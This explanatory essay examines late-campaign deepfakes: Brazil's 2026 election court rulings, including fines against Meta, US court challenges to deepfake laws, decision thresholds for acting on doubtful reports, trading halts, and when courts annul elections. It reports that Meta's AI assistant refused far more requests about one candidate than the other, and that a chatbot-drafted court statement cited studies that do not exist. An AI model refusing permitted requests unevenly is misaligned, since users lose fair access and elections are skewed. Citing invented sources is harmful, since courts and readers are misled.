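Brazil's new rules applied to the 2026 presidential election, which had its first round on 4 October and a run-off between President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Flávio Bolsonaro on 25 October. The election courts handled many cases. The first two rows of the table come from Spagnuolo (2026), *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026*, and the last from Meio News (2026), *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno*.

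| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on disinformation and online advertising, by 1 October | About 3,400 | 9,571 |
| Their share of all election cases | 4.1% | 11.4% |
| Technology cases about the presidential race | 325 | 804 by 21 October |

Most of the 9,571 cases concerned irregular online propaganda, such as improper paid promotion, so the total is a poor measure of the number of deepfakes. Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* cites a narrower count of 403 court decisions on deepfakes since 2020, and a 356% increase in 2026. There seem to be no public figures on how many new synthetic posts appeared during the two 72-hour periods or how quickly platforms removed them.

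The TSE could act fast. On 21 October it suspended posts after Lula's campaign complained about artificial content on 32 profiles, according to Estado de Minas' *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula* (2026). The ban for the run-off began the next day, so the order can't have depended on it. iG's *TSE dá 24h para que Meta e X expliquem envio de material* (2026) reports that the court then gave Meta and X 24 hours to explain how they were distributing political material, and ordered a human review of a video that Instagram had removed.

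The court also tried to stop repeat offences. *TSE proíbe Nikolas e Marçal de republicar conteúdos removidos* (Brito, 2026) describes an order of 19 October that barred two politicians, Nikolas Ferreira and Pablo Marçal, from republishing removed content. On the eve of the run-off, a judge cited earlier rulings on their posts and banned them from publishing false content until the vote, with a fine of R$100,000 for disobedience (Jornal de Brasília, *TSE proíbe Nikolas e Marçal de publicarem conteúdo falso até a eleição*, 2026). Such an order works only against people the court can identify.

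### The case against Facebook

The most detailed record of a platform's compliance comes from a complaint by Lula's coalition, which accused Meta of restricting its posts and favouring Bolsonaro. The TSE issued 17 urgent orders, which Facebook's Brazilian company had to follow until the end of the run-off. The opinion of the judge in charge, Marco Aurélio Bellizze, in the TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*, assesses the results. Three of the orders concerned synthetic content:

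| Order | Bellizze's finding |
|---|---|
| Make new synthetic content unavailable during the banned period, and stop paid promotion on time | Facebook did not prove that it had switched off paid promotion |
| Check the labels on 1,204 posts | Facebook complied |
| Correct the mechanism for labelling synthetic content | Facebook did not prove that it had done so |

Bellizze's list of findings has no separate entry on whether new synthetic content was removed during the banned period, which matters most for a late fake. The other orders covered, among other things, the reach of posts, advertising accounts and a network of 255 suspicious profiles. Facebook carried out several orders late and others only in part. Its AI assistant had refused 98.1% of requests about one candidate and 24.7% of those about the other before the company corrected it.

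On 10 November the court unanimously fined Meta R$7.5 million, equal to nine days of penalties. Bellizze based the amount on Meta's delays, incomplete compliance and poor information, some of which arrived in a foreign language or only as totals. Macia (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas*, adds that Bellizze rejected a finding that the company had disrespected the court. The fine is therefore evidence that Facebook was slow and opaque, but weak evidence that it left deepfakes online.

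The ruling partly upheld the coalition's complaint. According to Richter (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições*, the court will keep investigating whether Meta favoured any candidates, and there is no date for a final judgment. Meta calls the accusation false and unfounded. Bellizze wrote that proving an intention to favour candidates would take robust evidence, which this quick procedure could not provide.

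He said the procedure leaves no room for expert examination or complex technical evidence, so complainants must bring their proof with them. A candidate who discovers a cloned recording on the Friday before a vote might have to find a forensic specialist the same day. The judge could shift the burden of proof, but if an unknown person posted the recording, the burden could fall only on the platform, which probably knows no more about the file's origin than the candidate does.

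An expert quoted by Correio Braziliense (2026) before the campaign expected much of this. He saw the rules as progress but warned that false content often spreads faster than institutions can respond, and that differences in jurisdiction and the platforms' own criteria hinder their response.

### A deepfake rule applied to a live interview

Some courts have used the technology rules against ordinary journalism. The Instituto Sivis, which monitors free speech in Brazilian elections, examined 666 cases from 17 to 29 August and found 108 relevant to its monitoring, including 46 about AI. *Regras do TSE para IA e redes estão sendo aplicadas contra jornalistas* (Desideri, 2026) reports that courts applied technology rules beyond their original purpose in five decisions.

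In the state of Piauí, a city councillor said in a live television interview that Lula's Workers' Party had strong links to two criminal organisations. The regional court fined the councillor, the journalist Silas Freire and the broadcaster. It reasoned that linking a party to organised crime without supporting facts went beyond political criticism. The court cited a rule against deepfakes among its legal grounds, although nobody had used AI.

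The rule in question may be Article 9-C of the campaign rules. Its first sentence bans "fabricated or manipulated" content that spreads plainly false facts, and doesn't mention AI. A court could stretch "fabricated" to cover a baseless accusation, but almost any disputed statement in an interview could then fall under a rule against deepfakes.

In Alagoas, another regional court fined a publisher for reporting that a politician had ordered R$400 million of municipal pension money invested in a financial institution that later went into liquidation. The court also ordered the article's removal and banned the publisher from repeating the accusation. To justify the ban, the judges applied to the publisher a duty that social networks have to stop banned content from reappearing.

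Desideri writes for a newspaper, and newspapers have an interest in this question. Five decisions among 108 also aren't many. But both fines were against identifiable journalists or publishers, who are much easier to find than the maker of an anonymous fake.

On 1 September the TSE ruled that the deepfake ban covers only election propaganda, and only content realistic enough to pass for a real recording. Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) reports that the court voted 4 to 3 against urgent action over an AI video in which Jair Bolsonaro endorsed his son at a party convention. The decision could affect more than 50 pending cases, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026). It came about a month before the first round, which left campaigns little time to learn what the rule meant.

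### Free speech in the American courts

American judges have been far less willing to accept such laws because the First Amendment strongly protects political speech, including some deliberate lies. California passed two election deepfake laws in September 2024. AB 2839 let candidates and others sue people who knowingly or recklessly spread materially deceptive election content, mainly in the 120 days before a vote. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove such content within 72 hours of a report.

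Christopher Kohls, who had used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice to parody one of her campaign adverts, sued immediately. AB 2839 allowed parody if it carried a label in letters as large as any others in the video. Kohls argued that the label would fill the screen in his video and ruin the joke. In October 2024 federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". He thought people could answer a deceptive video with speech of their own.

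California replied that a rebuttal comes too late when a convincing fake appears just before a vote. It also stressed that the law covered only deceptive content spread by people who knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and that labeled parody remained legal. Corrections usually take time to appear, which supports the state's first point. But a candidate suing under AB 2839 would also have had to find the poster, prove the deception and get a court order in time, so the law might not have been any faster than a correction.

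Mendez ruled against both laws in August 2025. He struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment. In a challenge that X and the video site Rumble had joined, he ruled that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that generally prevents states from holding platforms liable for what their users post. California could appeal these trial court rulings, but they left both laws unenforceable at the end of that month.

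Minnesota's law, which has survived longer, makes it a crime to spread a deepfake without the consent of the person depicted in order to harm a candidate or influence an election. Since 2024 the ban has applied in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and from the start of absentee voting before an election. The start of absentee voting makes more sense as a starting date than a fixed number of days before an election, because the first voters' decision windows begin to close then.

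Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator, challenged this law as well. The state answered that the law covers only deepfakes that a reasonable person would take for real, so it does not apply to labelled parody. In January 2025, federal judge Laura Provinzino refused to block the law. She agreed that Kohls faced no real threat of prosecution and found that Franson had waited too long to ask for urgent relief. An appeals court upheld her decision later that year. Neither court decided whether the law is constitutional. X brought its own challenge in April 2025.

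In the Minnesota case, the state submitted a statement by the Stanford researcher Jeff Hancock on the dangers of deepfakes. Hancock had used a chatbot to help draft the statement, which cited studies that do not exist. Provinzino refused to consider it.

### A joke, a real recording and a stranger abroad

| | Satire | Genuine late recording | Anonymous foreign poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-window ban | At risk in Brazil even with a label, safer where the ban requires realism | Lawful, but its subject can claim that it is synthetic | Out of reach, so everything depends on the platform |
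| 48-hour ruling | Exempt in France | Protected unless obviously false | The judge can order a platform to act, perhaps after the vote |
| Three-hour removal | Depends on whoever sends the notice | May disappear before anyone has checked it | Can work if somebody notices the post early |
| Silence period | Depends on whether it counts as campaigning | News organisations may be unable to report it | Almost no effect |

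A satirist in Brazil might escape the 72-hour ban because it appears in an article on election propaganda. The realism test from September concerned the permanent deepfake ban, so it is unclear whether the test also protects an obviously unreal video, such as one of a candidate dancing with a dinosaur, from the 72-hour ban. A platform that has to remove banned content immediately will probably take the video down before that is settled. South Korea bans only material that is hard to tell from reality, so the same video is more likely to be allowed there.

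Brazil's burden of proof particularly endangers genuine recordings. Suppose an employee secretly records a candidate taking a bribe and posts the audio two days before the vote. The candidate calls it AI-made, and the judge makes the employee prove that it is lawful and true. The employee can't show at which stage they used AI, because they didn't, and the original file may reveal who made the recording. Singapore instead puts the risk on the candidate by punishing false declarations, though a candidate who expects to lose anyway may still make one.

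Foreign posters can ignore fines and prison sentences. A ban can still require a platform to remove their posts, and Brazil's rule that platforms must remove copies without a new order would have helped against the remaining copies of the Talarico videos. But the platform has to recognise that the first copy is synthetic and that an altered copy is the same video. It can do nothing about messages forwarded by email, and Brazil exempts consensual messages to closed groups.

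## Procedures for deciding before the facts are known

Legal action cannot recall a fake that people are already forwarding by email, so recipients may have to decide before they know whether its content is true. They can wait for better evidence, take a step they can reverse later, or act now and accept that they may be wrong. The best choice depends on how likely the content is to be true and how much harm each mistake would do.

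### When a doubtful report is worth acting on

Suppose that *p* is the probability that a report is true, *L* the loss from ignoring a true report, and *C* the cost of acting on a false one. Ignoring the report has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, and acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. Acting is therefore better when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Suppose a railway controller receives a picture of a damaged bridge, and an accident would cost £50 million and a needless stoppage £100,000 (both figures are invented). The threshold is 100,000 / 50,100,000, or about 0.2%. A controller who is 99% sure that the picture is fake should still stop the trains, so the stoppage at Lancaster could be right even though the photograph was doubtful.

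The answer is only as accurate as the estimate of *L*. A damaged bridge causes an accident only if a train reaches it before anyone else raises the alarm. If the chance of that is one in ten, *L* falls to £5 million and the threshold rises to about 2%.

Other decisions have very different thresholds. Suppose a share cost $100 before an alarming picture appeared and now sells for $99.70. If the picture is genuine, the price will drop to $97, and if it is fake, the price will return to $100. Selling loses 30 cents if the picture is fake, and holding loses $2.70 if it is genuine. An editor who thinks that publishing a forged recording is four times as bad as withholding a genuine one is in the opposite position, because acting wrongly is worse than failing to act.

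| Decision (invented figures) | Cost of acting on a false report | Loss from ignoring a true one | Act if the chance that it is true exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the trains | £100,000 | £50 million | 0.2% |
| Sell the share | $0.30 | $2.70 | 10% |
| Publish the recording | 4 units of harm | 1 unit of harm | 80% |

It can be reasonable for a trader to sell because of a picture that is probably fake, or for an editor to hold back a recording that is probably genuine.

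### What a short delay is worth

The formula compares acting now with never acting, but waiting a few minutes will often bring better evidence. Suppose the controller thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge picture is real and can phone someone who lives beside the bridge. The call takes five minutes, and there is a 2% chance that a train reaches the bridge in that time.

| Option | Expected cost |
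|---|---|
| Ignore the picture | 1% × £50 million = £500,000 |
| Stop the trains at once | 99% × £100,000 = £99,000 |
| Phone first, then decide | 1% × 2% × £50 million = £10,000 |

Phoning first is the cheapest option here. It would remain cheaper than stopping at once until the chance of a train arriving in those five minutes reached about 20%. The table assumes the neighbour's answer is always right. If the neighbour overlooked real damage one time in 20, the expected cost of phoning first would rise to about £34,500.

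The controller can also slow the trains during the call, so that drivers have a better chance of stopping before they reach any damage. A reversible step like this makes waiting less risky. Few steps are completely reversible, though. Train delays can't be undone, and people can get hurt in an evacuation that turns out to be unnecessary.

### When the hoaxes keep coming

If one such picture in 100 is genuine, stopping for all of them means 99 needless stoppages, costing £9.9 million, for each real collapse where a £50 million accident is prevented. But if hoaxers send so many pictures that only one in 1,000 is genuine, the needless stoppages cost £99.9 million. The chance that a picture is genuine is then 0.1%, which is below the threshold for stopping. Hoaxers could therefore make a railway that follows the formula ignore a picture of a real collapse.

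Making checks cheaper works better than making the controller more sceptical. If a camera at the bridge reduced the cost of each false report to £5,000, the threshold would fall to 0.01%, and checking all 999 fakes would cost about £5 million. The controller should also judge each kind of source separately, because an increase in fake pictures from strangers doesn't make a call from a driver who has just crossed the bridge less reliable.

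Hoaxers may also react to the railway's policy. If every picture stops the trains, anyone who enjoys causing disruption has a reason to make another. The harm from a needless stoppage then includes the hoaxes it encourages, which is another reason for checks that passengers and hoaxers don't notice.

### Asking somebody else

An inspector at the bridge and an officer who compares a missile warning with raw radar data both use a second channel, which is a source of information that the first report can't have influenced. Two accounts that post the same picture count as only one source.

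The person deciding also has to choose the channel used to verify a request. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup doubted an email asking for secret payments. A video call with what looked like the company's finance chief and other colleagues removed those doubts, and the employee transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million). Fraudsters had faked both the email and the call. Phoning the finance chief on a number from the company directory would probably have exposed them.

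A question that only the real person can answer also works. Later that year, a Ferrari executive asked a caller who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, which book Vigna had recently recommended, and the caller hung up.

A trader has less freedom to check because competitors may not wait. In the earlier example, the price may drop to $98 while a trader spends a minute looking for a second source. Trading programs that require a second source have the same problem whenever the news is true. A trading halt removes this disadvantage by making everyone wait.

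### How American exchanges stop trading

US exchanges halt all share trading when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) lists the thresholds for these halts, known as circuit breakers. The Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan sets limits for single stocks relative to their average price over the previous five minutes.

| Procedure | Trigger | Length of halt | Hours (New York time) |
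|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | Index down 7% | At least 15 minutes | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. |
| Market-wide, level 2 | Index down 13% | At least 15 minutes | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. |
| Market-wide, level 3 | Index down 20% | Rest of the day | Any time |
| Single stock, mainly larger companies | Price stuck at a limit 5% above or below the average for 15 seconds | 5 minutes, with a possible extension of 5 more | 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. |
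| Single stock, most others | The same, with a 10% limit | The same | 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. |

Shares priced at $3 or less have wider limits, and many limits double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

Neither the Pentagon picture, which moved the index by about 0.3%, nor the false AP tweet of 2013, which moved the market by about 1%, would have triggered the market-wide breakers. A breaker sensitive enough to catch them would stop the market on many ordinary days. The single-stock limits are more useful against a fake about one company. If a stock collapsed today as suddenly as that of United Airlines' parent company did in 2008, the rules would normally pause trading long before the shares had lost three quarters of their value.

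Exchanges can also halt a company's shares because of news, regardless of price movements. StoneX's *Trading halts*, a broker's guide, lists one Nasdaq code for a halt before the release of important news and another for a halt that gives investors time to absorb it. These halts have no fixed length, so an exchange can wait for the company to confirm or deny a report. This is useful when a chief executive's resignation letter is forged, but a false report of an explosion concerns no particular company, so there is no obvious share to halt.

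The protections are weaker at night. Five US exchanges start an overnight session on 6 December 2026, running from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., according to The News International's *Wall Street goes 23/5 from Dec 6* (2026). The single-stock limits and the first two market-wide breakers don't apply at 2 a.m., and fewer people are awake to deny a fake that appears then. The new session does have its own rules on limit orders, which set the worst price a trader will accept, and some futures have a 7% price limit overnight.

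### Do halts calm prices?

Comparing paused shares with other shares is misleading, because exchanges pause the shares whose prices are already moving most. Researchers need to estimate what would have happened to the same shares without a pause.

*How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) compares 1,513 pauses on Nasdaq between 2010 and 2014 with similar price movements from before the pause rule existed. The orders traders placed during the pauses gave a good indication of later prices. But prices became more volatile before a pause and for up to 30 minutes after it, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

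Newer evidence from Tokyo supports the opposite conclusion. The exchange there sets its limits in yen, so the percentage move that triggers a pause varies between about 1.5% and 3% depending on the share's price. This variation has little to do with how volatile the share is, which makes it almost a natural experiment. In *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, Kasahara and Yamada (2026) used the variation to study 500 large companies over seven years, with data from the exchange. They estimate that a pause reduced volatility in the next half hour by about 31%. The median pause lasted only three minutes, and about 14% of the initial price movement had reversed by the time trading resumed.

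The Tokyo study better isolates the effect of an individual pause, but it can't show whether having the rule makes people sell sooner, because every share in it was subject to the rule. Most of the pauses also came at the morning opening, before continuous trading had begun, so traders had no chance to rush to sell ahead of them. The benefit was smaller for volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling, and those are the conditions in which a frightening fake is most dangerous.

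For market-wide halts, the best American evidence comes from four days in March 2020, when the 7% circuit breaker stopped trading during the first Covid panic. The New York Stock Exchange concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) from the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), calls the evidence on calming inconclusive, partly because three of the halts came around the opening, when prices are normally most volatile and then settle anyway. It found no apparent harm from the halts. The index fell further after all four, and on 16 March it was down more than 12% at its lowest point.

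### The rush before the halt

The prospect of a trading halt can hasten selling if investors fear they won't be able to sell once it starts. Economists call this the magnet effect because the threshold seems to pull the price towards it. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a model in which volatility and trading rise sharply as the market nears a halt. They found the same pattern in S&P 500 futures trading from 2013 to 2020 (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*).

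China's experience fits this account. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker with a 5% threshold. It stopped trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abandoned it. Hui Chen, the lead researcher on the model, told Vereckey that a tight threshold is likely to backfire in a market where large movements are normal.

An industry study that the SEC cites found no magnet effect at 7% or 13% in March 2020. It argued mainly that the index kept falling after the 7% halt and then settled at levels unrelated to either threshold, but this is little evidence of how the index reached 7%. The index's movement on 11 March, when it fell by 6.07% and turned back without a halt, is more persuasive. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) describes the evidence overall as mixed.

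None of these studies isolates halts that followed a false report. Halts ought to work better after false reports, because the price should recover once traders know the truth. An older study of the New York Stock Exchange, which Hautsch and Horvath summarise, found that prices tended to keep moving in the same direction after halts caused by news, but to reverse after halts caused by a temporary surplus of buyers or sellers. A halt caused by a fake starts out like a news halt and becomes more like the other kind when somebody exposes the fake. The fire department took about 20 minutes to deny the Pentagon explosion even after the picture had begun to spread widely, so a five-minute pause may end too soon to help.

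### Holding a late recording

An editor with an unverified recording usually has good reason to wait, because a newspaper can still run the story the next day but can't make readers forget an accusation once it is published. The BBC's editorial guidelines accordingly put accuracy ahead of speed.

In September 2004, eight weeks before the US presidential election, CBS broadcast a report based on memos that criticised George W. Bush's service in the National Guard. Within two weeks the network admitted that it couldn't prove the memos were authentic. An independent review blamed the network's rush to be first with the story.

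Holding back can also be a mistake. In October 2020 the *New York Post* published emails from a laptop said to belong to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Many news organisations treated them warily, and Twitter blocked links to the story for about two days. In 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that experts it commissioned had authenticated thousands of the emails, although they couldn't verify most of the data on the copy they examined. The wariness was reasonable given what editors knew in 2020, but people voted without knowing what the experts later found.

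In the last hours before a vote, holding a recording becomes as irreversible as publishing it, because after the polls close it can no longer inform anyone's vote. Newsrooms can prepare by agreeing in advance who makes the decision, which checks are essential and when the person in the recording must have a chance to reply. For a serious accusation, a sensible minimum is one confirmation that doesn't depend on the file or on whoever supplied it, such as a witness to the conversation. If the deadline arrives without one, the newspaper holds the recording, even though an 80% threshold for publishing means it will sometimes withhold a genuine one.

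### Why nobody can pause an election

Voters can use the same formula. Someone who is considering switching candidates because of a clip, and who thinks switching over a fake is as bad as ignoring a genuine clip, should switch only if the clip is more likely genuine than not. A voter with an early ballot at home can also wait a few days. But an election has no equivalent of a trading halt to give all voters another 15 minutes, and many will already have voted.

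Authorities have postponed elections when people couldn't vote safely. New York stopped its primary on 11 September 2001 and held it two weeks later. Postponing a vote because of a fake is much harder to justify. Officials would have to reprint material, find staff and decide what to do with the ballots already cast, and the current officeholders might stay in power longer. A delay would also reward the forger. If a cheap video could delay an election, any side behind in the polls would have a reason to make one.

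In Norway, a two-thirds majority in parliament can order a new election if an extraordinary event, such as a cyber-attack or disinformation campaign, has prevented a significant part of the electorate from voting. The rule could apply if a fake announcement that polling stations had closed kept enough people at home, but it wouldn't apply if a fake changed how people voted.

### What a court needs before it annuls a result

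In most countries, an election can be overturned only if a court finds that a breach of the rules may have changed the outcome. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, compares how much proof countries require.

| Country | Proof of effect |
|---|---|
| Germany | A "concrete and not entirely remote possibility" that the error affected the distribution of seats |
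| Austria | The breach could have influenced the result, which the court presumes if the broken rule exists to prevent manipulation |
| Norway | It is more likely than not that the breach influenced the result |

In Germany, the constitutional court can void an entire election only if it also finds that letting the distribution of seats stand would be intolerable. Otherwise, it has to correct as little as possible.

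Austria's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential run-off of May 2016 without evidence that anyone had manipulated the count. Officials had broken the rules on counting postal votes and had given early results to selected media. The irregularities in the count affected nearly 78,000 ballots, more than Alexander Van der Bellen's winning margin of about 31,000 votes. He won again when Austria repeated the run-off in December.

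A court can't count the voters a fake persuaded the way it can count mishandled ballots. In the earlier example of a candidate who loses by one percentage point, a fake that reached 5% of voters would have had to switch one viewer in ten to change the result. A German court might regard that as more than a remote possibility. A Norwegian court would need evidence that it probably happened, which nobody is likely to have. The Austrian presumption would probably not help the candidate either, because an anonymous video doesn't break the rules for handling ballots.

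The Venice Commission recommends a high threshold, "genuine and objective doubts" about the result, but considers it too demanding to require definite proof of an effect. The person who challenges the result normally has to supply the evidence. The Commission also recommends allowing three to five days to lodge a complaint and the same for a first decision, though it accepts that complicated campaign cases may take longer. Finding out who made a fake and who saw it could easily take months.

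On 2 December 2024, Romania's constitutional court confirmed the result of the first round of the presidential election. The government then declassified intelligence reports, and on 6 December, two days before the run-off, the court annulled the first round on its own initiative. It concluded from the reports that voters had been manipulated through the opaque use of digital technology and AI, and that undeclared money had paid for campaigning. The decision didn't rest on a particular deepfake, so it is a weak precedent for annulling a vote over a late recording. The election wasn't held again until May 2025.

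The Venice Commission said that a court annulling an election should identify the violations and the evidence precisely, and should not rely on classified intelligence alone. It thinks foreign interference can justify annulment, but finds it hard to see how the content of a candidate's own campaign messages could. It did not rule on whether the Romanian decision was right.

A court can sometimes limit a rerun to the districts where something went wrong, but not when a video has circulated nationwide. Rerunning the whole election doesn't recreate the original vote, because voters know the first result and the campaign has changed. If courts annulled elections readily, a party that expected to lose could anonymously post a fake about its own candidate and later cite it as grounds for a second vote.
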